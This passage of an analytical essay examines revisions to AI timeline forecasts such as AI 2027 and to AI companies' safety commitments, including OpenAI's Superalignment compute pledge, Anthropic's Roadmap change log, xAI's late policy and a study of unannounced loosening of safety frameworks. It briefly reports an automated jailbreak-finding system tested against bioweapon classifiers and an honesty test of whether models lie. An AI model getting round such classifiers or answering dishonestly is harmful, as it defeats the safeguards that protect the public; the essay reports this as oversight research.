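Defenders of Kokotajlo and Lifland usually say that revising the forecast was part of their job. A forecaster who kept saying 2027 after changing their mind would mislead everyone who relied on the date. The frequent updates also let readers see how uncertain the two were.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first year of their scenario with events and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. They had predicted a score of 85% on a software engineering test by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. They had predicted annualized revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. They also disclosed an error in a graph published with the scenario. Coding ability had advanced at 66%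 of the pace shown on the faulty graph, but at 104% of the pace their original model implied.

Few forecasters make predictions that can be checked this way. Anthropic had also predicted very powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but said a more precise one would have been better.

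Krishnan's objection points to a different duty. Someone who uses a date to persuade governments can't reasonably treat it as a private guess when it changes. "AI 2027" has a year in its title, and the title reached many people who never read the notes. The scenario was also meant to have influence. Lifland told AXRP that scenarios are a good way to reach a wide audience, and that a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument. It did reach powerful people. Vice-President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in an interview in May 2025, and Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project.

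Still, this duty differs somewhat from the duty to keep a promise, because Anthropic could have kept its pledge by pausing, despite the drawbacks, while the forecasters had no decent way to make AGI arrive in 2027. They owed their audience an honest date at the start and corrections that reached the people who had seen the original. By this standard, their weakest decision was to put a year in the title that was earlier than the lead author's median and explain the difference in a separate announcement. The later revisions were an improvement. Anthropic's critics similarly put much of the blame on the original pledge.

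A new title would have helped in November 2025 but would have become misleading within a year. AI 2027 could have avoided both problems by including a range of dates beside its title from the beginning, although a range would probably have attracted fewer readers.

### When revisions are a sign of error

The forecasters may have revised honestly without revising well. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a simple test of revisions in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987): nobody should be able to predict the direction of a rational forecaster's next revision. He found that many published forecasts failed this test because successive revisions tended to go in the same direction. He suggested that people absorb surprising news too slowly.

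The test applies to probabilities, not to median dates, which can move later simply because time passes. Suppose an event has a constant 20% chance of happening each year. The chance that it has not happened after m years is 0.8 to the power m, which falls to one half when

m = ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1

The median is therefore 3.1 years away today. If the event has not occurred a year from now, the median will still be 3.1 years away, so the median date will move one year later every year until the event occurs.

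Even the probability that an event happens by a fixed deadline can fall repeatedly without the forecaster making a mistake. In this example, the event has a 20% chance of happening each year, which gives it a 67% chance of happening within five years. If it doesn't happen in the first year, only four years are left and the probability drops to 59%. After a second uneventful year it drops to 49%. These declines are offset by the chance each year that the event happens and the probability rises to 100%. The expected probability after the first year is therefore still 67% (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 59%). Repeated changes in one direction are a warning sign when they are larger than the passage of time explains.

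The passage of time explains little of the revision to the *AI 2027* forecast. Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. If the yearly chance of the forecast event had stayed constant, the median would have moved by only the nine months that passed. Most of the shift therefore reflected a change of view, which the 2026 updates then more than reversed.

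From 2018 to November 2026, he clearly moved his dates eleven times, first four times earlier, then four times later, then three times earlier. The direction changed at only two of ten opportunities. If each direction were a coin toss, two or fewer changes would happen about 5% of the time. Lifland's dates follow a similar pattern. This is weak evidence that both men reacted too slowly to news, as Mowshowitz complained, because median dates move later as time passes without the milestone being reached, the early figures are reconstructions, the milestones changed, and the two men influenced each other.

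A second test checks for the opposite fault, overreaction. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin proved the result described earlier, that a rational forecaster's beliefs should on average move only as much as their uncertainty falls. A round trip fails this standard. Suppose someone gives AGI by the end of 2027 a 50% chance, lowers it to 20%, and then returns to 50%. The squared movements add up to 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, but the person is as uncertain as at the start. Kokotajlo's dates made roughly this kind of round trip between early 2025 and late 2026. A single round trip can be bad luck, because a sound forecaster will sometimes receive misleading evidence and then better evidence.

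Critics can also make forecasts worse. A forecaster who expects to be mocked for a large revision will be tempted to publish it in several small steps, which look more consistent. Each step then makes the next one easier to predict, and readers meanwhile rely on a date the forecaster no longer believes.

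## Capability targets and safety deadlines at the same companies

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* had made no safety commitments. If people judge them less harshly than Anthropic, the reason could be who they are as much as what kind of statement they revised. OpenAI, Anthropic and the leaders of both companies have given dates for both AI capabilities and their own safety measures. Elon Musk and his company xAI have done the same.

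### OpenAI's fifth of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years and said it was "not guaranteed to succeed". It also committed 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this work over the same four years. It attached no such caution to the computing commitment, and had less need to, because it decides how to use its own chips.

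OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI reassessed the team's much smaller budget every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for more. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

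It is harder to say when OpenAI broke the commitment. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI could have spread it evenly over four years or left most of it for the last year, and on the most literal reading it has until July 2027. An even spread would have given the team only about 4% of the July 2023 total in the ten months before it closed, so the absence of the full 20% is weak evidence of a breach, and the refused requests are stronger evidence.

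More evidence came in April 2026 from a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the magazine that it had received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, and a researcher said most of that came from the oldest chips. The researchers believed OpenAI kept its better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. The percentages may exaggerate the shortfall, because the pledge covered a fixed amount from 2023 and OpenAI's total has grown. But when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic.

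OpenAI called the team's closure a reorganisation. According to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, it had moved the researchers into its wider research division. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, thanked Leike and described an approach based more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones.

In August 2024 Altman also restated the commitment. He wrote, in a post reproduced by NDTV, that OpenAI would allocate at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". Under this wording, OpenAI's existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT could count towards the 20%. OpenAI had originally said that its work on controlling superintelligence came on top of that existing work. Altman's wording has some support in the original announcement, because OpenAI had expected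 many teams to contribute to controlling superintelligence.

Kahn wrote that the shortfall cast doubt on whether people should trust OpenAI's other public commitments. Holmes saw some merit in the reorganisation but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Mowshowitz, still angry two years later, wrote that he is "especially enraged" when people volunteer a promise, let others act on it, and then say it was never realistic. He described a similar experience of his own and admitted that he should have seen it coming.

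Leike told the New Yorker that the effort had been "a pretty effective retention tool". He ran the team and was describing whether people stayed at the company, so his remark is better evidence that people relied on a commitment than anything Anthropic's critics have produced about its pledge to pause.

Kahn and Mowshowitz both focus on the computing power and say little about the four-year goal. OpenAI made both statements in the same announcement, so its reputation can't explain this difference in attention. The goal was uncertain and not yet due, whereas OpenAI could have supplied the chips if it had wanted to.

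### OpenAI's dates for automated research

In October 2025, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced that the company aimed to have an AI system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. Altman wrote that the company "may totally fail at this goal". The Information called the announcement a "very specific prediction".

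A target like this is partly a forecast and partly a plan, because OpenAI can put more staff and chips into automating research. Missing it would be evidence of how hard OpenAI tried as well as how well it forecast.

OpenAI soon described the 2028 target differently. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 "we may have a significant fraction of our research" done by AI systems "in tandem with our own researchers". The Decoder reported in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* that the company was "backing away" from full autonomy. The article left open whether the reasons were technical or social, and did not accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise. Three months later OpenAI was again describing its target as "an automated AI researcher by March of 2028", so it is unclear how much the target had changed.

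The first target came due in September 2026, and OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met it. OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) had reported the same few-day standard in March, so OpenAI did not invent it to fit the result.

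As evidence for its claim, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. The median researcher by usage used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out, these figures show how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI also reported that success rates had generally risen since January. However, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and those tasks are shorter than the few days in the definition. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left the uncertain cases out of its charts.

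Journalists were wary of the announcement and wanted better evidence, even though OpenAI reported meeting its goal. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI itself had set and defined the goal, measured the result and published the grade.

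OpenAI's 2023 safety plan and its 2025 capability targets both involved building an automated researcher. The safety plan, Superalignment, aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which would then do much of the work of making smarter systems safe. In September 2026 OpenAI still gave help with safety work as a reason for automating research. It gave a date for the automated researcher but not for solving alignment, and wrote that it did not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely.

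Altman has defended his changes of position in general terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes a New Yorker passage in which he says some people want a leader who will be sure of something and stick with it, but AI is a field where "things change extremely quickly". Rapid change is a good reason to revise a forecast or a research plan, but a weaker reason to withhold computing power, because OpenAI had based the amount on what it had already secured.

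### Anthropic's forecasts

Amodei has attached dates to several forecasts. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025 he said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. In October 2025 he said this had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, a narrower claim than many listeners had understood him to make in March.

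Anthropic introduced its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding goals, with version 3.0 of its safety policy. In the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) calls it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. This forecast is very hard to prove wrong, because the arrival of such systems in 2030 would not show that early 2027 had been implausible.

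The safety goals in the same document are easier to check because most had a target date. For several of them, Anthropic also said how confident it was of success, which makes those goals close to forecasts of the company's own performance. Readers who know that Anthropic was only moderately confident have less reason to feel misled if it fails, but they may also suspect that it will try less hard.

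### The Roadmap's change log

Anthropic's dated log of changes to the Roadmap had twelve entries by October 19, 2026. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives the old wording of goals the company has completed or changed. The following table covers the goals it had closed by that date.

| Goal | First target date | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | High | Done by April 2 |
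| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | High | Done March 29 |
| Plan a highly isolated research environment | May 15, 2026 | None given | Moved to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that traces outputs to a particular model | September 30, 2026 | None given | Done on time |
| Publish policy proposals | July 1, 2026 | None given | Met, in Anthropic's view, by a framework dated June |
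| Uphold Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Moderate to high | Loosened in July, retired in October partly unmet |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside hunters do | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | Done October 6, 2026 |

Anthropic met the last of these goals almost three months early. It had promised to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as effective as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It built an automated system and tested it on eight questions against three generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. In the 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. The system took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

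This is a strong result, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the test and judged the outcome itself, as OpenAI did with its research intern. The original goal also mentioned chemical weapons, while Anthropic's reported comparison covered biological ones.

The clearest postponement came on May 5, when Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of its research environment project from May 15 to September 30. This phase was an inventory of the parts it would need to run its work under extreme security, with a first estimate of costs and timing. Anthropic said it had moved people to a broader effort to fix many smaller security weaknesses, which it thought would do more good. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible in the next year or two.

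Karnofsky had similarly argued that the old security requirements drew effort away from small, dull improvements. The postponement is therefore consistent with the reasoning behind version 3.0, and Anthropic announced it before the deadline passed. In October the company said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this goal but had not focused on physical security controls, which the project's description had included.

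Anthropic had also promised to update the public version of Claude's Constitution, which describes how its models should behave, within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July, in a small change that readers could miss, it "clarified" that the 90 days would run from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. A company normally rewrites such a document before it deploys a model trained on it, so the public may now wait longer to see the update. The change looks like a weakening, although Anthropic recorded it in the log with both the old and the new wording.

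The October change to this goal was larger. Anthropic had said it would "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models are aligned, which means searching hard for flaws in those arguments. It did some of this work, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It had also promised to check a sample of its training data against the Constitution. It did so at first, but stopped running the checks routinely because they found nothing its other reviews had missed. Eighteen days after the target date, it retired the whole goal, saying it needed time to consider which goals work best for alignment.

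Anthropic had a better reason for dropping the data checks than for doing too little red-teaming. It had tried the checks and found that they added nothing, and a later run on another sample also found nothing. It gave no comparable explanation for the red-teaming shortfall. The company has said it will "strive to avoid" lowering its goals simply because it can't carry them out, and the red-teaming shortfall comes closer to that than anything else in the log.

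In the May version of the Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) said it expected to be consistently carrying out systematic alignment audits by the time its systems could automate research, perhaps in early 2027. The October version repeats the date and the expectation, but Anthropic has retired the goal that set a deadline for this work. The only part of the work it promises to continue is updating the public Constitution.

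Other changes made the Roadmap more demanding. In October Anthropic added physical security at data centres to its broad security goal but kept the July 2027 deadline. It also set two new policy goals. One is to publish a proposal on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, or explain why it decided not to. Its data retention goal had offered a similar choice, and Anthropic closed that goal in May by announcing that it would not set a further one because other internal processes would create enough pressure.

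Few people seem to have treated these changes as broken promises. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) covered the October update and the new policy goals but did not mention the retired alignment goal. Mowshowitz had objected in the spring to how the company described the Roadmap's contents. "We need new words for things," he wrote, because these were public goals that Anthropic would not call commitments, while the policy's commitments were not really commitments either.

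### Musk's dates and xAI's late policy

Musk has predicted for years that AI will soon be smarter than people. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024 he said AI would probably surpass the smartest human the following year, or within two years. At Davos in January 2026 he said this might happen by the end of the year, and no later than 2027.

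His date slipped by about a year in the 21 months between the last two of these forecasts. A median date can move that much just because time passes, so the slip is weak evidence that he forecasts badly. A better criticism is that he never specified a test for "smarter", so nobody can settle whether his forecasts came true.

xAI's safety deadline was much easier to check. The company was one of sixteen that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety policy. In February 2025 it published a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracked the Seoul promises, found that xAI, Meta, Mistral and most of the other signatories had not met every part of their promise.

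xAI gave itself until May 10 to publish the finished version and missed the date. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, credited the Midas Project with noticing. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, connected the delay to the company's record, writing that xAI "isn't exactly known for its strong commitments to AI safety" and describing how its chatbot, Grok, would undress photos of women on request.

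xAI still had not finished the policy in July, when it released a more capable model. *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) contrasted this with Musk's warning that AI is more "dangerous than nukes". xAI (2025) dated its finished policy August 20, a little over three months late. Model Republic put the delay at six months because it counted from the February deadline for the Seoul commitments.

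The timing made this delay worse. A safety policy is supposed to govern decisions such as whether to release a new model, so each release during the delay went ahead without the finished policy to guide it. A forecast published three months late deprives readers of some information, but it was never meant to restrain what the forecaster did in the meantime.

### What the reactions follow

People reacted differently partly because one statement was a target and the other was a commitment. A report mildly noted OpenAI's more cautious tone when it softened its description of the 2028 target, while people spoke of betrayal when its safety researchers did not get the computing power they had been promised. The harm also differed, because OpenAI softened the target 21 months before it was due, when nobody had yet lost anything by it, whereas the researchers had already spent months on work they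 could not do properly without the chips.

The length of a delay explains less of the reaction to it than how the company announced it and what it affected. Anthropic postponed the first phase of its research environment by four and a half months, and xAI's policy was a little over three months late, yet xAI's shorter delay made headlines. Anthropic had announced the new date in advance and given a reason, and the delay affected one project among many. xAI's delay affected its entire safety policy, which it had promised to governments.

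Reputation also matters, since Wiggers cited xAI's in his report. It can make people doubt good news too. Gear Live complained that OpenAI had graded itself, though the same complaint applies to Anthropic's success with jailbreaks. But a good reputation did not protect Anthropic in February 2026, when newspapers reported that it had dropped its central safety pledge. In October, Anthropic retired a partly unmet alignment goal from its Roadmap and attracted far less attention. Both were safety statements by the same company in the same year, so the distinction between forecasts and commitments cannot explain the different reactions. The pledge was more important, and Anthropic had presented it as binding, whereas it had said from the start that the Roadmap's goals might change.

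The audience may matter as much as any of these factors. The people who follow safety deadlines most closely often fear rapid progress in AI, so they have little reason to complain when a company lowers a capability target, and some will be relieved. An investor who bought shares because of OpenAI's plans for 2028 might react quite differently. Mild reactions to a lowered capability target could therefore mean that the people commenting did not want the company to meet it, rather than that they forgive forecasters more easily.

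Three companies can illustrate these explanations but can't show how much each one matters. The companies also word their capability forecasts and safety commitments differently. Two of Anthropic's remaining safety goals are due on January 1, 2027, close to when it thinks AI might automate research. One is an automated system for investigating attacks, and the other is comprehensive monitoring of its internal AI development. If Anthropic meets both goals in the summer of 2027 instead, and AI automates research then too, the company will have missed two safety deadlines, but its forecast will still be correct as written.

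## Which way safety policies change and whether readers are told

When Anthropic changes a goal in its Roadmap, it keeps the old wording online so that readers can compare the two. Companies rarely make changes to their main safety policies this easy to compare. In the dispute over Anthropic's pledge, Karnofsky wants people to judge amendments on their merits, which they can do only if they know about them. Many critics suspect that companies mostly use amendments to loosen their promises. In September 2026, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared successive versions of the policies one commitment at a time to test whether companies disclose their amendments and whether most amendments loosen commitments.

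### How Zhu traced the changes

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety policies and anything the developers had published about their revisions, such as changelogs or blog posts. Only seven developers had revised their policies, making 19 revisions in total. Zhu's main analysis covers twelve of these: four by xAI, two each by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each by OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean internet company Naver. Five of the other seven revisions were Anthropic updates that came with redlines, so readers could already see every edit.

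Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a company says what it will do, whether it "must" do it or only "may". Zhu matched each commitment in the older version with its counterpart in the newer one, then searched the newer version for commitments that had no counterpart. This produced 710 entries, each labeled retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document, or added.

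Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Rewording that left a commitment equally strong did not count. If a commitment became stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu recorded it as weakened.

The last step was to ask whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. If so, the change counted as announced. If the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not the direction, the change counted as partly announced. If the account named neither the commitment nor its group, the change counted as silent. Microsoft, for example, used to discuss improvements to its policy every six months and now does so at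 least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", so a reader can learn that the interval changed but not that it doubled, and this change counted as partly announced.

### The strict and lenient rates

So many changes were partly announced that Zhu calculated two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

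Anthropic made 86 material changes when it moved from version 2.2 of its policy to version 3.0. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The lenient rate counts only the changes it did not announce at all, which gives 27 / 86, or 31%. The strict rate also counts the partly announced changes, which gives (27 + 31) / 86, or 67%.

Anthropic announced that it had removed its unilateral pledge to pause, and explained the decision at length. It was less open about other changes. It had promised a comprehensive assessment of a model after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure of the resources used to develop it, or after six months of further improvements. Anthropic announced a new schedule of Risk Reports but never mentioned that it had dropped these triggers. It also stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than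 the baseline, and moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document. Its account of the revision, which runs to more than 14,000 words, mentions neither change.

In the eight revisions that came with an account, 252 of 392 material changes were silent or only partly announced, a strict rate of 64%. The lenient rate was 30% (118 changes). Zhu found that companies listing more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unannounced, and that the account's length mattered less. Eight revisions are too few to be confident of either pattern.

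These rates exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting all 88 material changes in those revisions as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%.

### Whether companies loosen or tighten their policies

The following table gives Zhu's counts for each revision. "Loosened" includes commitments that the company removed or moved to another document.

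| Revision | Loosened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 (2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
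| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 (2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions (2025–2026) | 43 | 23 | 22 | no account | no account |

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) loosened them. Most changes were loosenings in nine of the twelve revisions. No single company explains the result. When Zhu excluded each developer in turn, the share of changes that loosened commitments stayed between 67% and 78%, and it was lowest without Anthropic. The share was 70% without the 54 commitments that moved in both directions.

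The finding that 75% of changes loosened a policy excludes the 173 new commitments that companies added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the share falls to 48%. That is probably too generous, because some new commitments are only statements that a company "may" do something. Still, a reader given only the 75% figure could easily conclude that the policies are shrinking, when several have grown.

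Which figure matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who joined a company because of a particular promise should look at changes to existing promises, which usually loosen them. A regulator who wants to know how much a company has promised overall should count additions too. Neither figure shows whether a policy as a whole became weaker, because both count every change equally, whether the company dropped a promise to pause training or a promise to keep a list.

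The counts also can't separate amendments that reflect learning from those that loosen a policy, since one amendment can do both. By Zhu's count, OpenAI's 2025 revision mostly loosened its policy, but one change was to stop testing safeguards by re-running capability tests on the protected model. OpenAI had come to think this approach was "flawed" and replaced it with a fuller assessment of each safeguard.

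In version 2.0 of its safety policy, from October 2024, Anthropic replaced its original commitment to pause with a statement that, if it could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu records this change, made 16 months before the revision that caused the outcry, as a silent weakening. Part of the pledge survived, since version 2.2 still required Anthropic to pause training a model that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. Even so, Zhu's entry supports Mikhail Samin's complaint that the company had quietly weakened its policy over time.

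### Whether companies announce loosening less often

On the strict measure, which counts partly announced changes with unannounced ones, companies failed to clearly announce 130 of the 187 changes that loosened a commitment (70%) and 28 of the 54 that strengthened one (52%). The odds that a change was not clearly announced were about twice as high for a loosening. The rate was higher for loosenings in seven of the eight revisions, although the difference was tiny in some of them. In Anthropic's version 3.0, for example, the rates were 77% for loosenings and 75% for strengthenings.

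The gap almost disappears on the lenient measure. Companies said nothing at all about 33% of loosenings and 30% of strengthenings, a difference that could easily be chance. They seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often, but are vaguer about the direction of the change when they have loosened a commitment.

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. She described how specialisation can stop anyone in an organisation from seeing the sum of its small departures from the rules. By analogy, the people who write a changelog record the changes they meant to make and miss the rest, which should hide loosening and strengthening about equally. The second is that organisations show outsiders a flattering picture of themselves, so unflattering changes become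 harder to see.

The strict result fits the second explanation better, as Zhu argues, but the lenient result fits the first at least as well. Neither result shows that anyone meant to hide anything. People writing a changelog may focus on the new parts of the policy because they are keen on them. The comparison also rests on only 54 strengthenings, two of them from OpenAI.

### How much weight the figures can bear

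Language models did most of the coding. Versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies in the study, produced the first set of labels and ran the reliability checks. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45, which led to one change. No other person coded the policies independently.

The line between "silent" and "partly announced" shifted a lot during the work. When Zhu reran the first stage three times, the models used the "partly announced" label far more often than the original coding had. Zhu re-examined 249 disputed entries, had new copies of the model code them without seeing the earlier labels, and then settled the remaining differences. This moved 84 entries from silent to partly announced. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate is much more robust.

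The strict figure has its own weakness, because it depends on the line between announced and partly announced. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries as announced, partly announced or silent. Their agreement with Zhu was 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a company had announced a change fully or partly, and they had little effect on the totals. For the same sample, the two models' labels gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, and Zhu's gave 58%.

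The rates also depend on the unit of counting. If a company loosens five related promises and mentions the group in one vague line, that counts as five unannounced changes. When Zhu instead counted by section of the policy, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The higher figures are more useful to someone who cares about a single promise, and the lower ones to someone deciding which parts of a document to reread. Zhu had no comparable figures for other industries' standards, so nobody can yet say whether these rates are unusually high.

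### Google DeepMind's lost number

Stelling and colleagues ran into the same problem while scoring twelve companies' policies, because Google DeepMind and xAI revised theirs before the work was finished. They found that both had made some commitments weaker or less specific without clear justification. They also warned that a company's practices may not change when its written policy does. A company could tighten its internal procedures while simplifying what it publishes.

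Google DeepMind announced version 3.0 of its policy in September 2025 with a post titled "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework". By Zhu's count, the revision loosened 17 commitments and strengthened seven. The post clearly announced three of the strengthened commitments and none of the loosened ones.

One of the 17 was the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 2.0, a model reached it if the model "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Under version 3.0, someone must already have used the model in this way, and progress must be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Under version 2.0, an outsider who measured a doubling from 2020–2024 rates would have had a strong case that Google DeepMind had crossed its own threshold. The company could now answer that a doubling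 is not substantial, or pick another period for comparison. The old wording also left some room, since "2x" was only an example, but it gave both sides a number to start from. Such numbers have become more useful since METR began estimating how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic.

The definition of this threshold became less precise. Google DeepMind's post said the company had "sharpened" its threshold definitions, which a reader would naturally take to mean the opposite, so Zhu counts the change as only partly announced.

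Stelling and colleagues list other changes in the same revision. The company had said it "will" update its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) through further testing and new analysis of threats. It now says it "may" do so if monitoring after release shows a need. It replaced the three internal councils it had named as overseeing the policy with an "appropriate governance function". It also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

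The company's next revision, in April 2026, instead strengthened more commitments (ten) than it loosened (six). The company clearly announced eight of the ten changes that strengthened commitments but, again, none of those that loosened them.

### xAI's unexplained revisions

xAI loosened 43 commitments in four revisions and explained none of them. In February 2025 it had committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them. According to Stelling and colleagues, its August version says only that the company "may" give such experts, or government agencies, unredacted versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases became a statement that it "may" notify them.

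The February document was a draft, which warned readers that it would change. xAI did not have that excuse in June 2026, when it dropped a numerical test for releasing a model. The earlier rule required a model to answer dishonestly less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. That limit was lenient, but outsiders could check whether xAI had met it, which they cannot do with the "acceptance criteria" and "margin of security" that the company now applies to each risk.

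xAI's silence covers good changes as well. The same four revisions strengthened 23 commitments and added 22, and the company did not explain those either. Carelessness or indifference would account for this pattern at least as well as concealment. Its readers are in the same position either way, since they must compare the documents themselves to find out what xAI still promises.

### Changelogs at Meta and Microsoft

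Meta's 2026 revision shows that a company can announce an awkward change plainly. Meta wrote in the changelog that it had changed the rule for models with a "high" level of risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The new rule is stricter in one respect, because Meta must have strong additional evidence that its protections will withstand attack and reduce the risk to a moderate level. Zhu counts the change as an announced weakening.

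A year earlier Meta had been less open. By late March 2025 it had replaced the file for version 1.1 of its policy with an edited one, without changing the version number or publishing an account of the edits. Anyone who had downloaded the original would have had no reason to look for a new one. Most of the edits were trivial, but one narrowed the scope of the whole policy from models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones to only those that exceed them. Zhu's silence rates do not include replacements of this kind.

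Microsoft had the highest rate of unannounced change. It clearly announced three of 21 material changes in its 2026 revision, in a changelog of fewer than 300 words. Even a good changelog omits changes that a redline would show. For version 3.1, a small revision, Anthropic's redline marks all five material changes, but the company clearly announced only three in its changelog and version history.

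### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* loosened the policy in one well-known way. It allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but if the other developer has none, even very weak safeguards would meet it.

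Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Experts were split over the revision as a whole, and several commended OpenAI on social media.

Zhu treats this change as announced because it appears in OpenAI's changelog. OpenAI wrote there that it would "clarify our focus on marginal risk" and outline its approach for "maintaining responsible safeguards" if another actor released a dangerous system. Someone who read only that sentence could miss that OpenAI had given itself permission to lower its safeguards, so "partly announced" would also have been a defensible label. The coders understandably disagreed about cases like this.

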